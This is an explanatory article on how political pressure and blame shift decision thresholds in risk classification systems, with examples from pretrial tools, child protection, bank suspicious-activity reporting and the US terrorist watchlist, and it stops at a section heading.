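# Political pressure on decision thresholds in automated risk classification systems

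## What is a decision threshold, and what does moving it do?

A risk classification system estimates how likely a person or case is to be dangerous, then acts on every case whose estimate reaches a set level, called the decision threshold. Courts in the United States consult such systems when deciding whom to hold before trial, border authorities use them to choose travellers for inspection, and police use them to compare faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Security agencies do something similar, without computing a score, when they decide whom to put on a terrorist watchlist.

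All of these systems make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless case that the system flags, and a missed positive (or false negative) is a dangerous case that it does not flag. The public usually hears about the second kind. An institution that is blamed for missed positives but seldom for false ones has a motive to lower its threshold, whether or not the evidence justifies it. The result is threshold drift, used here to mean a change in who gets flagged that no new evidence about accuracy, base rates or harms justifies. Recognising drift requires some idea of what a justified threshold would be, which decision theory provides.

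### From data to score to action

A classifier turns recorded facts about a case into one number, the score. The simplest designs add up points. Many American pretrial tools count prior convictions, arrests, missed court dates and pending charges, according to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026). In other designs, engineers fit a statistical model to past cases, choosing the weight for each fact that best reproduces the known outcomes.

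In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) write the step from score to decision as a single condition: the system flags a case if s(x) ≥ τ and otherwise leaves it alone. Here x stands for the facts, s(x) for the score and τ for the threshold. Some systems have several thresholds, called cut-points, which divide the scores into classes such as low, medium and high risk. Many systems also let an official depart from the recommendation, which is called an override.

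Turning a score into an action discards information. On a 100-point scale with a threshold of 70, a person who scores 70 gets the same treatment as a person who scores 98, while a person who scores 69 faces no action. The system has the least basis for deciding about the people whose treatment depends on the threshold's exact position.

### The trade between the two errors

If the operator lowers that threshold from 70 to 50, the system still flags everyone it flagged before, and it also flags people who score between 50 and 70. A few of the newly flagged people are dangerous, so missed positives fall, but the rest are harmless, so false positives rise. Moving the threshold changes both counts unless the people between the two settings are all dangerous or all harmless, which practically never happens in real data on rare dangers.

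The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector screening in American security agencies, explains that the frequency of false positives and false negatives depends on the test's accuracy, the threshold and how common the target is. A more accurate test reduces both errors. At any given accuracy, moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores without changing the order of the cases leaves the available trade-offs unchanged. An agency that promises to miss fewer dangerous people must therefore either find better information or flag more harmless people.

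The share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all screened cases that are truly dangerous. The National Research Council worked through an example of a moderately accurate test with a threshold that catches half of all liars. If criminal suspects take the test and half of them are guilty, 81% of those who fail are lying. If employees take the same test with the same threshold and one in 1,000 is a security risk, the figure is 0.4%.

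In Pollanen's formula, the odds that a flag is right equal the odds that a random case is dangerous multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the tool is to flag a dangerous case than a harmless one. If 3% of defendants would commit a violent felony before trial, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for its "high risk" label to be right half the time. According to published evidence, current tools have ratios between 2 and 6, so roughly 6% to 16% of their flags for violence would be correct.

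### The cost rule

Choosing a threshold also requires knowing how harmful each kind of error is. Let C_FP be the harm from a false positive, C_FN the harm from a false negative, and p the probability that a particular case is dangerous. For simplicity, we assume that correct decisions do no harm.

Flagging the case does harm only if the person is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the case alone does harm only if the person is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice, or at least no worse, when (1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN. Rearranged, that gives the rule:

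**Flag when p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).**

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), the standard reference in machine learning, Elkan tells the designer to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives the formula above from that principle.

The threshold depends only on the cost ratio, which is how many times worse the decision-maker judges a missed positive to be than a false positive. The threshold is 1 / (1 + cost ratio), the form that *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses for allocating donor kidneys. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A cost ratio of 99 lowers it to 0.01, and a ratio of 999 lowers it to 0.001. At a ratio of 999, the system should flag a person who has a 99.9% probability of being harmless, because that follows from how the decision-maker weighed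 the two errors.

The rule also works in reverse, so a threshold of t implies a cost ratio of (1 − t) / t, even if nobody wrote one down. Doctors are used to reading thresholds this way. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that acting at a 5% risk means accepting up to 19 false positives for each true positive, and says that a threshold must be chosen for medical rather than statistical reasons. Software developers have often been less careful, and many classifiers flag at a probability of 0.5 by default. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes this default as a convention without a clear principle behind it, well motivated only if the model is correctly specified and the two errors do equal damage.

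Operators also set thresholds without explicitly comparing the harms of different errors. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) lists two common methods: fixing the share of dangerous cases the system must catch, or matching the number of flags to the staff available to handle them. Both still imply a judgment about how harmful a false positive is relative to a missed case. If an agency doubles its reviewers and lowers the threshold to keep them busy, it acts as though a false positive had become less harmful, although the effect on the person wrongly flagged has not changed.

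The rule works only if p is a calibrated probability, so that, for example, about five in every hundred cases scored at 5% turn out to be dangerous. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that a score that only ranks cases from safer to riskier is not enough. Calibration also makes it possible to distinguish drift from a response to evidence. If an attack or a new study shows that a danger is more common than analysts had thought, the estimated probabilities rise and more people cross the same threshold. If neither the probabilities nor the harms change, the rule gives no reason to flag anyone new.

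### An invented screening example

The numbers in this example are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. An agency screens 10 million people, of whom 100 are dangerous, and can run its classifier at either of two thresholds. At the higher threshold, the classifier catches 80% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. At the lower threshold, it catches 95% and wrongly flags 1%.

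| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people caught | 80 | 95 | +15 |
| Dangerous people missed | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| Harmless people flagged | about 10,000 | about 100,000 | about +90,000 |
| Flags that are correct | 1 in 126 | 1 in 1,054 | |

Lowering the threshold catches 15 more dangerous people but also flags about 90,000 more harmless ones, or 6,000 for each extra catch. Under the cost rule, the change is justified only if missing one dangerous person is at least 6,000 times as bad as flagging one harmless person. The tradeoff looks better in percentages, because detection rises from 80% to 95% and 99% of harmless people are still not flagged.

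Across everyone it flags, the lower threshold produces about 1,050 false positives per catch. This average is far below the 6,000 false positives for each additional catch because it includes the 80 easy catches that the higher threshold also finds. The average can therefore mislead. If an official honestly judges a missed case to be as harmful as 2,000 false positives, and each false positive counts as one unit of harm, the total harm is 200,000 units with no screening, 110,000 at the lower threshold and 50,000 at the higher one. The official can correctly say that the lower threshold does less harm than no screening, but the higher threshold does less harm than either. Anyone defending a lower threshold has to show that flagging the additional people is justified, and the programme's overall performance doesn't show that.

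Accuracy, the percentage of all decisions that are correct, is a misleading measure here. The higher threshold scores about 99.9% and the lower one 99.0%. A system that flagged nobody would score higher than either, at 99.999%, but would miss all 100 dangerous people. Flores and colleagues show that this happens because maximising accuracy means treating both kinds of error as equally bad. They also found that accuracy was the most common measure of classifiers at two of the three research conferences whose 2024 papers they surveyed.

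The invented figures are plausible. The European Union requires automated checks of air passengers' booking records. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm, Medlar and Głowacka, 2025) cites an estimate that the system would produce 500,000 false positives a year even if it were 99.9% accurate. Its true accuracy is secret. For the polygraph, the National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included 20 serious violators. A threshold low enough to catch 16 of the 20 would also wrongly classify about 1,600 loyal employees as deceptive, even if the test were more accurate than the polygraph is likely to be.

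### Estimate and value judgement

A score is an estimate that outcomes can show to be wrong. If a tool gives a group of defendants a 5% chance of violence and 2% of them go on to commit any, its estimate was too high. Outcomes can't test a threshold this way, because counting missed attackers and delayed travellers doesn't establish how many delays are worth accepting to stop one attacker. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) separates the score from the threshold by holding a risk model fixed and applying different thresholds, each expressing a different ethical priority, and describes the choice among them as "rarely neutral". The National Research Council reached the same view about the polygraph. Science could describe the trade-off, but choosing a balance required value judgements, so the council wanted elected officials or their designees to choose.

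Value judgments also enter the estimate itself, because somebody has to decide what the score predicts. Pollanen notes that 20% to 30% of American defendants are re-arrested for something before trial, while only 2% to 5% are re-arrested for a violent felony, and a tool built to predict the first can look far more useful than one built to predict the second. Philosophers who write on inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting a hypothesis, go further. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports their view that choices of method inside a statistical test can themselves affect public policy, so those choices should also take into account the consequences of both errors. This is a fair point about how scores are produced, but the threshold is still where those consequences are weighed most directly, and where someone can change the weighing without changing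 the science.

Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and estimated the false positive rate they would accept for the sake of safe travel. For air travel it was 14.7%, which in the invented example would mean flagging nearly 1.5 million harmless people. The researchers offer Finns' high trust in their authorities as one possible explanation, but they also doubt that people can properly account for privacy harms to others. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, since few respondents would expect to be pulled aside themselves.

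The harm from a false positive also depends on what the flag leads to. A second look at a suitcase takes minutes, but a person refused boarding may lose a job or miss a last visit to a parent, and a person detained loses their liberty. It can therefore make sense to set several thresholds for the same score, with low ones for mild measures and high ones for severe measures. A threshold that made sense for extra searches does not carry over when an agency starts using the same list to keep people off planes.

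### Written standards of evidence

Courts used thresholds long before anyone computed a score. A legal standard such as "beyond a reasonable doubt" sets how convinced an official must be before acting, so changing the standard changes who is acted upon. The US Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *In re Winship* is a clear example. A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, and the boy faced up to six years in a training school. The judge applied the civil standard, preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), and acknowledged that the same evidence might not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Justice Brennan, writing for the Court, reversed the finding because the Constitution required the higher standard. He rejected the suggestion that the two standards hardly differ, since the difference had decided the outcome in this case.

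Justice Harlan essentially stated the cost rule in his concurrence in *In re Winship* (1970). He argued that if criminal cases were tried on a preponderance of the evidence, juries would free fewer guilty people but convict far more innocent ones, so the choice of standard should reflect how bad society thinks each error is. Nine years later, in *Addington v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court said a standard of proof serves to "allocate the risk of error" between the two sides.

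Standards that officials apply outside a courtroom also work as thresholds, separating cases with enough evidence from the rest. Reasonable suspicion, for example, requires more than a hunch but less than probable cause, the standard for an arrest. It allows American police to stop a person briefly and is also the main standard for adding a name to the US terrorist watchlist.

The amount of evidence required is much harder to pin down. *Suspicion and Discretion in Policing* (Charbonneau and Glaser, 2021) explains that courts have avoided giving reasonable suspicion a number. In McCauliff's 1981 survey of federal judges, reported in *Burdens of Proof* (1982), 164 judges put it at 30% on average. In *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), 124 mostly state judges averaged 42%, with a standard deviation of 22.5 points, compared with 7 points for "beyond a reasonable doubt". In a 1988 case that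 Charbonneau and Glaser cite, a federal appeals court suggested that a chance of about one in forty would meet the reasonable suspicion standard. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 42% implies that a missed positive is 1.4 times as bad as a false positive, and a threshold of one in forty implies that it is 39 times as bad.

Several judges told McCauliff that percentages mislead, because these standards call for qualitative judgements and their meaning changes with the context. Still, officials do seem to share some understanding of the standards. Nix (2023) gave 396 police officers in six states traffic-stop scenarios taken from appeals court decisions, and their judgements of reasonable suspicion followed the facts and agreed with the rulings. This is evidence of a shared understanding, though officers answering a survey have clear facts and nobody to blame them for a wrong guess. The judges'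 average percentages also rise in the right order, from reasonable suspicion to reasonable doubt. Officials seem to agree fairly well on which standard is stricter, but rather poorly on how strict the looser ones are.

A written standard differs most from a numerical threshold in the records it leaves. A classifier leaves a score for every case, including the ones it did not flag, so an analyst can rerun last year's cases at this year's threshold and count the people who would have been treated differently. An official who applies a written standard leaves a decision and perhaps some reasons, but no score. Over several years, officials may come to accept weaker evidence under the same wording, with no change in a recorded setting to show it.

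## Why do missed cases push thresholds down?

When an agency screens someone and lets them through, and that person then kills, the mistake has a date, a victim and a file with an official's name in it. False alarms are harder to trace. The harmless people whom a system flags are scattered, many never learn why an official searched or refused them, and none can prove that they would have done no harm. They also bear most of the losses. A traveller who misses a flight because of a false alarm loses the fare and misses an appointment, and neither loss appears in the agency's budget.

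Blame for a missed case can reach officials within days. In January 2006, seven-year-old Nixzmary Brown died of a beating in her family's Brooklyn apartment. New York City's child protection agency had received two hotline reports about her and further calls from her school, but had left her at home. The *New York Post* ran front-page stories about her for nine days in a row. *Government Reactions to Tragedy* (Heath, 2023) reports that the agency disciplined six workers a week after the death, suspending three without pay, and that city council members called on its director to resign in February. It also reports that removals of children from their homes, which had fallen steadily for five years, rose from 1,944 in 2005 to 3,876 in 2006.

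Under the cost rule, if a missed case does R times as much harm to society as a false positive, the right threshold is 1 / (1 + R). Officials feel only part of either harm. If they feel a share a of the harm from a false positive and a share b of the harm from a missed case, the threshold that suits them is 1 / (1 + (b/a) × R). Suppose R is 19, which gives society a threshold of 5%. An agency that feels half the harm of a missed case and a twentieth of the harm of a false positive will prefer a threshold of about 0.5%. It will then also flag everyone whose estimated risk is between 0.5% and 5%, although nobody has falsified an estimate. A scandal raises b overnight, which lowers the threshold officials prefer even though the danger hasn't changed.

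Heath models child protection in much the same way. An investigator removes a child when the probability of maltreatment exceeds γ times the harm of removal divided by the harm of maltreatment, where γ measures the distortion. The threshold is a plain ratio here because removal does some harm to every child, including those in real danger. An unbiased investigator has a γ of 1, and one with a lower γ removes too many children. Heath's examples of the personal consequences for investigators suggest why γ might fall. An investigator who leaves a child at home risks guilt and dismissal if the child dies, whereas removing the child takes time, paperwork and difficult conversations with the family.

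The same reasoning applies to terrorist watchlists. Bernstein, in *The Hidden Costs of Terrorist Watch Lists* (2013), argues that agencies have an incentive to list more people than necessary and little incentive to check their work. Bernstein says this harms the agents who use the list, public policy and society at large, as well as the people listed, and that neither the statutes nor the courts' doctrines can deal with such diffuse harm. Bernstein proposes building Bayesian updating into the process, so that an agency would compare its predictions with what listed people later did and revise its methods accordingly. University at Buffalo's *The New York Times Sunday Review quotes UB law expert* (2013) includes Bernstein's remark that there was "no indication" of any regular retrospective review. Without such a review, neither the agency nor outsiders can establish that it lists too many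 people.

### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Bernstein also argues that people overlook the effects of these incentives because they mistakenly assume that each extra false positive adds at least a little safety. In bank reporting, extra false positives may reduce safety.

American banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like money laundering. According to Takáts (2006), the government fines banks for failing to report what later turns out to be laundering, but never for reporting a legal transaction. AmSouth Bank paid $50 million for failing to file reports. Takáts's paper, *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, formally models the effects of such fines.

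In the model, a bank handles one transaction, which has a small probability of being laundering. If the bank pays to monitor it, the bank sees a high or low signal that is usually right but never certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government can't see the signal, because a short form can't convey everything a branch knows about its customer. It sees only whether the bank filed a report, and then chooses how hard to investigate. Because investigating uses resources, the government's optimal effort is proportional to the probability of laundering given what it has seen. If it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays the fine.

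A bank with a low signal therefore compares the fixed cost of reporting, c, with the expected cost of staying silent, β × I × F. Here β is the probability that a low-signal transaction is laundering, I is the probability that the government will discover it without a report, and F is the fine. Because β is never zero, a large enough fine always makes reporting cheaper.

Applying Takáts's formulas to invented numbers shows the consequences. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transactions are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is high for 108 transactions, of which 9 are laundering and 99 are legal. If the bank reports only those 108, one report in 12 is right, and one of the 892 unreported transactions is laundering. If the government's best effort then uncovers the truth about 74% of reported transactions and 1% of the others, it catches, on average, 6.7 of the 10 launderers.

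If each report costs the bank $100 to file, then once the fine exceeds about $8.9 million, the bank does better to report low-signal transactions too. It therefore reports all 1,000, which is the lowest possible threshold. The reports then carry no information, because each reported transaction has the same 1% probability of being laundering that it had before the bank looked. The government's best effort falls to about 9% per transaction, and on average it catches fewer than one of the ten launderers, which is worse than at the higher threshold.

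Fines can also be too low. A bank that expects a trivial penalty won't pay to monitor anything, and the government again catches fewer than one in ten. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions climb and then fall back to where they started. At that point society is worse off than with no fines, because the bank is paying for monitoring and paperwork that help nobody. Takáts proposes lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, so banks would pay for false positives. Surprisingly, fines should also fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more and a bank that doesn't report is already more likely to be caught.

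The American data partly fit this account. The Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, raised its fines for failing to file reports from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for laundering, however, peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that institutions seemed to be filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But the figures are national totals with no comparison group, and prosecutors had other priorities after September 2001.

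Better-controlled evidence from Italy is more encouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that had none. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. This fits Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure improves reporting and only excessive pressure ruins it. The model's extreme result also depends on all reports looking alike. If banks included their risk scores, investigators could start with the highest-scoring cases, however many reports the banks filed.

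### What agencies do after a publicised death

Takáts and Bernstein describe pressure in one direction, but the psychologist Kenneth Hammond saw policy as moving in both. His *Human Judgment and Social Policy* (1996) starts from the claim that uncertainty can seldom be eliminated, so error and injustice to some people are inevitable. He argued that a reform that reduces one kind of error increases the other, and the victims of the second kind multiply until their complaints are heard and policy swings back. In an earlier article, *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* (1992), Hammond, Harvey and Hastie complained that policymakers overlook existing methods for coping with uncertain judgements. They considered coping with uncertainty as necessary as reducing it.

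A threshold swings back and forth only if the public can see victims of both missed cases and overreach. This sometimes happens in policing. Heath cites research in which police departments made fewer arrests after widely publicised killings of Black people by officers. Hardly anyone pushes back against a secret list, so its threshold seems more likely to fall in steps and stay down.

Researchers have measured this pressure best in child protection. Heath searched the archives of 108 American local newspapers from 1999 to 2019 and identified 60 events in which coverage of a child's death and the child protection system was unusually heavy. Using data from 55 states and counties, home to about 82% of American children under ten, Heath then compared removals in each place that had such an event with removals in places that had not had one recently. In the two years after a heavily publicised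 death, the rate at which agencies removed children from home for the first time rose by 19%. In years without a publicised death, removals fell by 1.8% on average, and they rose by more than 19% in only 3.9% of those years.

Less-publicised deaths had no detectable effect on removals. When there were fewer stories, or none ran in the newspaper's first five pages, removals rose by much less or not at all. In New York, more than 50 children known to the agency have died every year since 2011, and none of those deaths produced a response close to the one that followed Nixzmary Brown's. If agencies were learning about risk from deaths, they should learn as much from an obscure death as from a famous one. Heath concludes that they respond mainly to scrutiny.

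Smaller studies have found similar patterns. Yelderman and Wood found that entries to foster care rose one to two months after an increase in news articles about child deaths. Heath's review of earlier work also includes studies in which media attention to crime led to harsher sentences.

England had a similar case on a national scale. Peter Connelly, a small boy known in the press as Baby P, died in August 2007 while on the at-risk register, and full details became public in November 2008. Councils ask a family court for a care order when they believe a child is suffering significant harm or is likely to. According to The Independent's *Sharp rise in care applications after death of Baby P*, monthly applications rose from 367 in June 2008 to 716 in December.

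That near-doubling exaggerates the effect of the publicity, because June was an unusually quiet month. Community Care, a trade magazine for social workers, reported 496 applications in October, just before the news broke, and 719 in December, a rise of 45%. The December figure was about 36% above the monthly average for 2007–08. Macleod, Hart and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of the Baby Peter Case on Applications for Care Orders*, found that applications had dipped about six months before the publicity and were already recovering by the summer. They suggest that new court procedures, introduced in April 2008, had temporarily discouraged councils from applying. Council staff also mentioned better detection of neglect and changes in the population. Several described "defensive practice", but only in other teams or agencies.

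The rise lasted, however, and seven years later Hammond's return swing had not happened. Guy, Blessington and Green (2012), in *Three weeks in November... three years on*, count 6,323 applications in 2007–08 and 10,218 in 2011–12. Solicitors Journal's *The rising demand of care applications* reports that the six highest monthly totals in five years all came in 2015, although many people had expected the numbers to fall back after the initial spike. It lists pressure from inspectors, and the risk-averse decisions that follow, among the likely reasons.

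### Six ways to move a threshold

An institution under pressure can flag more people in at least six ways, most of which leave the official threshold unchanged.

1. It can change the number, for example by flagging people at 50 points instead of 70, or by moving the cut-point between "medium" and "high".
2. It can reweight the inputs. If an old arrest now adds ten points instead of five, someone who used to score 65 reaches a threshold of 70 that has not moved.
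3. It can remove an output. A tool that can't recommend release leaves only the harsher options, a change that US immigration authorities made to their detention tool.
4. It can add exceptions that let certain groups or kinds of information through on weaker evidence. Rule changes of this sort are tempting after a near miss such as the failed bombing of an airliner in December 2009.
5. It can allow overrides in one direction only. Officials may flag a low-scoring person on their own judgement, say, but need a supervisor's signature to clear a high-scoring one.
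6. It can fail to remove old entries. A list that gains 20,000 names a year and loses 5,000 grows by 15,000 even if the standard for adding a name never changes, and it fills with people whom nobody would add today.

An auditor who checks only the recorded setting will catch the first of these and may miss the rest. Rerunning past cases is a better check, provided they go through the whole current procedure, including exceptions and overrides. Old entries need a separate test, in which reviewers judge a sample of them as if they were new nominations.

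### Telling correction from drift

A missed case can also show that the threshold really was too high. If a child dies after an agency ignored repeated calls from a school about the child's injuries, the agency has learned something, and under the cost rule it may then have to act on weaker evidence. Officials who lower a threshold after a disaster nearly always give this explanation, which is sometimes correct.

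One death is little evidence of how common the danger is. Suppose an agency has followed 100,000 children, of whom 100 died, and estimates the risk at 0.1%. One more death raises that estimate to about 0.101%, which doesn't justify removing 19% more children. The death may also expose a particular fault, such as reports from schools that nobody read. That can justify a large change, but then most of the newly flagged cases should involve the same fault.

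The most direct test is to check how many of the people flagged only under the new threshold turn out to be dangerous. If an agency says that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false positive, the share should be at least 5%. A lower share suggests that the threshold has drifted too low, unless the agency is prepared to defend a higher ratio in public.

By this test, the American removals look partly like a correction. Heath used a statistical model to predict which children an agency would have to investigate again within six months if it left them at home. After a publicised death, removals rose most among the 10% of children with the highest predicted risk and did not rise among the 40% with the lowest. Hospital admissions for injuries fell among children on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, by roughly one for every six additional removals.

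Racial differences in removals are a problem for the favourable reading. Agencies were already removing 62.7 Black children per 10,000, compared with 28.3 white children, and the gap widened by 8.67 per 10,000 after a publicised death. Removals rose more for Black children than for white children at the same predicted risk, even though in ordinary periods the Black children left at home were at lower risk than the white children left at home. Better information about danger is unlikely to produce that pattern. Heath declines to judge whether the lower threshold was right overall, because that depends on how the harm of removal compares with the harm of maltreatment.

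In England the best evidence comes from children's guardians, experienced social workers who represent children in court. Guy and colleagues surveyed 203 of them about 247 applications made in November 2011. The guardians considered 67% of the applications well timed, 29% late and 4% premature. In a similar survey about November 2008, guardians judged 44% late and 2% premature, although only 55 of the 269 guardians replied. The researchers interpreted the increase in applications as a correction, with councils acting sooner in cases that had already met the legal standard.

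These percentages cover all applications, whereas the dispute is about the extra ones. If the survey is representative of 2011–12, about 430 applications that year were premature. Even if all of them were among the 3,895 that councils had added since 2007–08, they would make up only 11% of the increase. The guardians' answers about alternatives to court are less reassuring. They saw a possible alternative in about 15% of cases, which by the same arithmetic could be up to 38% of the increase. The guardians had also lived through the same scandal as the social workers they were judging, and many named it as a reason for the rise. Cafcass, which employs most of them and published the survey, gave the press a more worried account. The Independent's *Children in care numbers soar* reports its view that some social workers were referring "lower level concerns" for fear of under-reacting. Correction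 seems to explain much of the English increase, and drift some of it.

Outcomes in borderline cases would be stronger evidence than opinions about them, but the effect of removal is hard to measure because nobody can see how a removed child would have fared at home. Doyle (2007), in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes*, addressed this problem by studying Illinois, where a rotation system assigned families to investigators almost at random. Some investigators removed children more readily than others, so similar children had different chances of entering foster care depending on the investigator. By comparing the children's later delinquency, teenage motherhood and employment, Doyle could measure how removal affected those about whom investigators disagreed. According to Heath, this work and a later study found that removal made outcomes worse for older children in borderline cases, while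 studies elsewhere found that it helped younger ones. Lowering the threshold for all ages could therefore help toddlers but harm teenagers. Heath also cites a study of Ontario by Warburton and colleagues (2014), in which one publicised death led to more removals of older children, who then finished high school less often and relied on welfare more.

### US Bank and the cost of looking

Pressure can also raise a threshold if the institution pays for the false positives itself and nobody notices the missed cases. U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, was in that position. The *Statement of Facts* (2018) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, which the bank's parent company accepted as true, describes what the bank did.

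From 2004 the bank used software that scored transactions every month by how unusual they were for the customer. Investigators reviewed the highest-scoring ones and decided which to report. On the vendor's advice, the bank fixed the number of alerts instead of the score that would trigger one. It cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew, so a transaction needed an increasingly high score to be reviewed. Bank employees acknowledged in internal documents as early as 2005 that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels". In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators.

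The bank also had evidence that most agencies lack. Its staff regularly sampled transactions just below the cut-off and investigated them as if they had triggered an alert. A 2009 memo asking for more staff described 47 such cases, of which 17 led to a suspicious activity report. (The memo called this 26%, but it is 36%.) By late 2011 the rate was between 30% and 80% in the four categories where staff ran the test. A threshold is clearly too high when up to 80% of the cases just below it warrant a report. In April 2012 the bank stopped running the test, mainly because it had no staff to act on the results, and an employee recorded a different reason in the minutes.

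A new compliance officer ordered an end to the fixed quota of alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with a fixed score threshold, but staff chose the score to produce about 500 alerts a month, so the volume of work stayed roughly the same.

After regulators intervened, the bank re-examined six months of transactions without the old limits. It found 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 more reports, covering about $719 million. Only 9% of the new alerts led to a report, a much lower share than in the samples taken near the cut-off, as one would expect when a search extends to less suspicious cases. The earlier tests showed that the threshold should fall, but not by how much.

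The incentives that lead banks to cry wolf also explain U.S. Bank's seemingly opposite behaviour, but they act at a different stage. The bank paid investigators to review every alert, while reading the finished reports was the government's job. This gives a bank reason to open few cases but report freely from those it opens. Penalties give it a reason to open more. In February 2018 the bank and its parent agreed to pay $613 million to four federal agencies, according to a law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). By then the bank had spent more than $200 million on its monitoring programme and increased its compliance staff by 156%.

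## Has the bar for the US terrorist watchlist fallen as the list grew?

Unlike U.S. Bank's staff, the officials who run the US terrorist watchlist have no scores they can use to test their threshold. They apply a written standard, reasonable suspicion, to secret files, and outsiders can see little more than the wording of the rules and the size of the list. The main wording has barely changed, while the list has grown from about 120,000 people at its launch in 2003 to more than a million. The list may have grown because officials came to accept weaker evidence under the same wording. It may also have grown because they faced more suspects, received more information about them, or failed to remove old names.

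### From a nomination to an airport gate

An intelligence officer, an FBI agent or a consular official starts the process by nominating someone for the watchlist. *Terrorist Watchlist*, a 2025 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what happens next. If the suspected link is to international terrorism, the nomination goes to the National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps a classified database called the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE). The center passes names from TIDE to the Threat Screening Center, formerly the Terrorist Screening Center. If the suspected link is purely domestic, the FBI investigates and sends the nomination directly to the Screening Center. The Screening Center, which the FBI administers, makes the final decision in both cases.

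The watchlist holds only what a screener needs to recognise a person, such as a name, date of birth, fingerprints or photograph, while TIDE holds the evidence against them. The Screening Center sends parts of the watchlist to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, and to border officers, visa officials, military bases and police. More than 500 private bodies, including college and hospital security forces, also have access to a subset, according to *Mislabeled as a Threat*, a report by the majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

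A police officer who stops a listed driver for speeding is told to be careful and to call the Screening Center, but the watchlist contains no account of what the driver is supposed to have done. The nominating agency and the two centres apply the threshold, and everyone who later acts on the list relies on their judgement. The driver usually learns nothing, because the government will neither confirm nor deny that someone is on the list. Being searched at every airport doesn't prove that a person is listed, since the Senate staff counted at least 22 reasons why an American traveller may face extra screening.

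TIDE has a looser standard than the watchlist. It is meant to cover anyone "known or appropriately suspected" of involvement in activities related to terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database* (2016). Classified documents from August 2013, obtained by the news site The Intercept, show about a million people in TIDE, of whom 680,000 were also on the watchlist. The watchlist's standard therefore seems to have kept some people off, although missing identifying details may explain part of the gap.

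### What the rules require

To put someone on the main list, officials must reasonably suspect that the person is engaging in terrorism, has done so, intends to, or helps to prepare or support it. In 2014 Christopher Piehota, then the Screening Center's director, told Congress that a listing must not rest solely on a hunch, a guess, constitutionally protected speech, or a person's race or religion.

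The standard does not require a conviction. TheBlaze (2014) quotes a passage from the 2013 rules that allows someone acquitted of terrorism charges to stay on the list. Jurors may have good grounds for suspicion and still acquit because they cannot find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

Reasonable suspicion has no official number here either, so the published rule is compatible with very different thresholds. If nominators applied 30%, the average in McCauliff's survey of judges, and estimated the risks correctly, at least 300,000 people on a list of a million would be involved in terrorism. If they applied the one in forty (2.5%) that an appeals court once suggested, the minimum would be 25,000.

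The cost rule calls for stronger evidence when the consequences are harsher, and the criteria for the sub-lists partly follow it. To put someone on the No Fly List, officials must have reasonable suspicion and also conclude that the person poses a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, the United States or an American government facility abroad. A threat of violent terrorism anywhere also qualifies if the person is capable of carrying it out.

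People on the Selectee List can fly, but they undergo enhanced screening and may have an air marshal on their flight. To be listed, a person must meet an extra test, which is secret. The government also keeps an Expanded Selectee List, which requires only reasonable suspicion. According to GAO, people on the expanded list do not meet the Selectee criteria but may be treated the same way. The expanded list in effect lowers the threshold for an enhanced airport search to reasonable suspicion without changing the Selectee criteria.

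Some people on the watchlist do not meet the reasonable suspicion standard. These "exceptions" have some connection to a known or suspected terrorist. They include relatives and associates and, according to Senate staff, people who endorse or incite terrorism but whose precise support for it is unknown. Good Morning America's *How 'the Terrorist Watch List' Works* reports that the 2013 rules already let agencies add relatives and associates without suspecting them of anything.

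Officials use the exceptions mainly to decide whether a foreigner may enter the United States. TSA also consults them when it vets port workers, and a US citizen listed as an exception may lose access to faster airport screening. A low threshold is easier to defend for these measures than for a flight ban. But the exceptions count toward the watchlist's total, so the total overstates the number of people the government suspects of terrorism.

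### People, records and names

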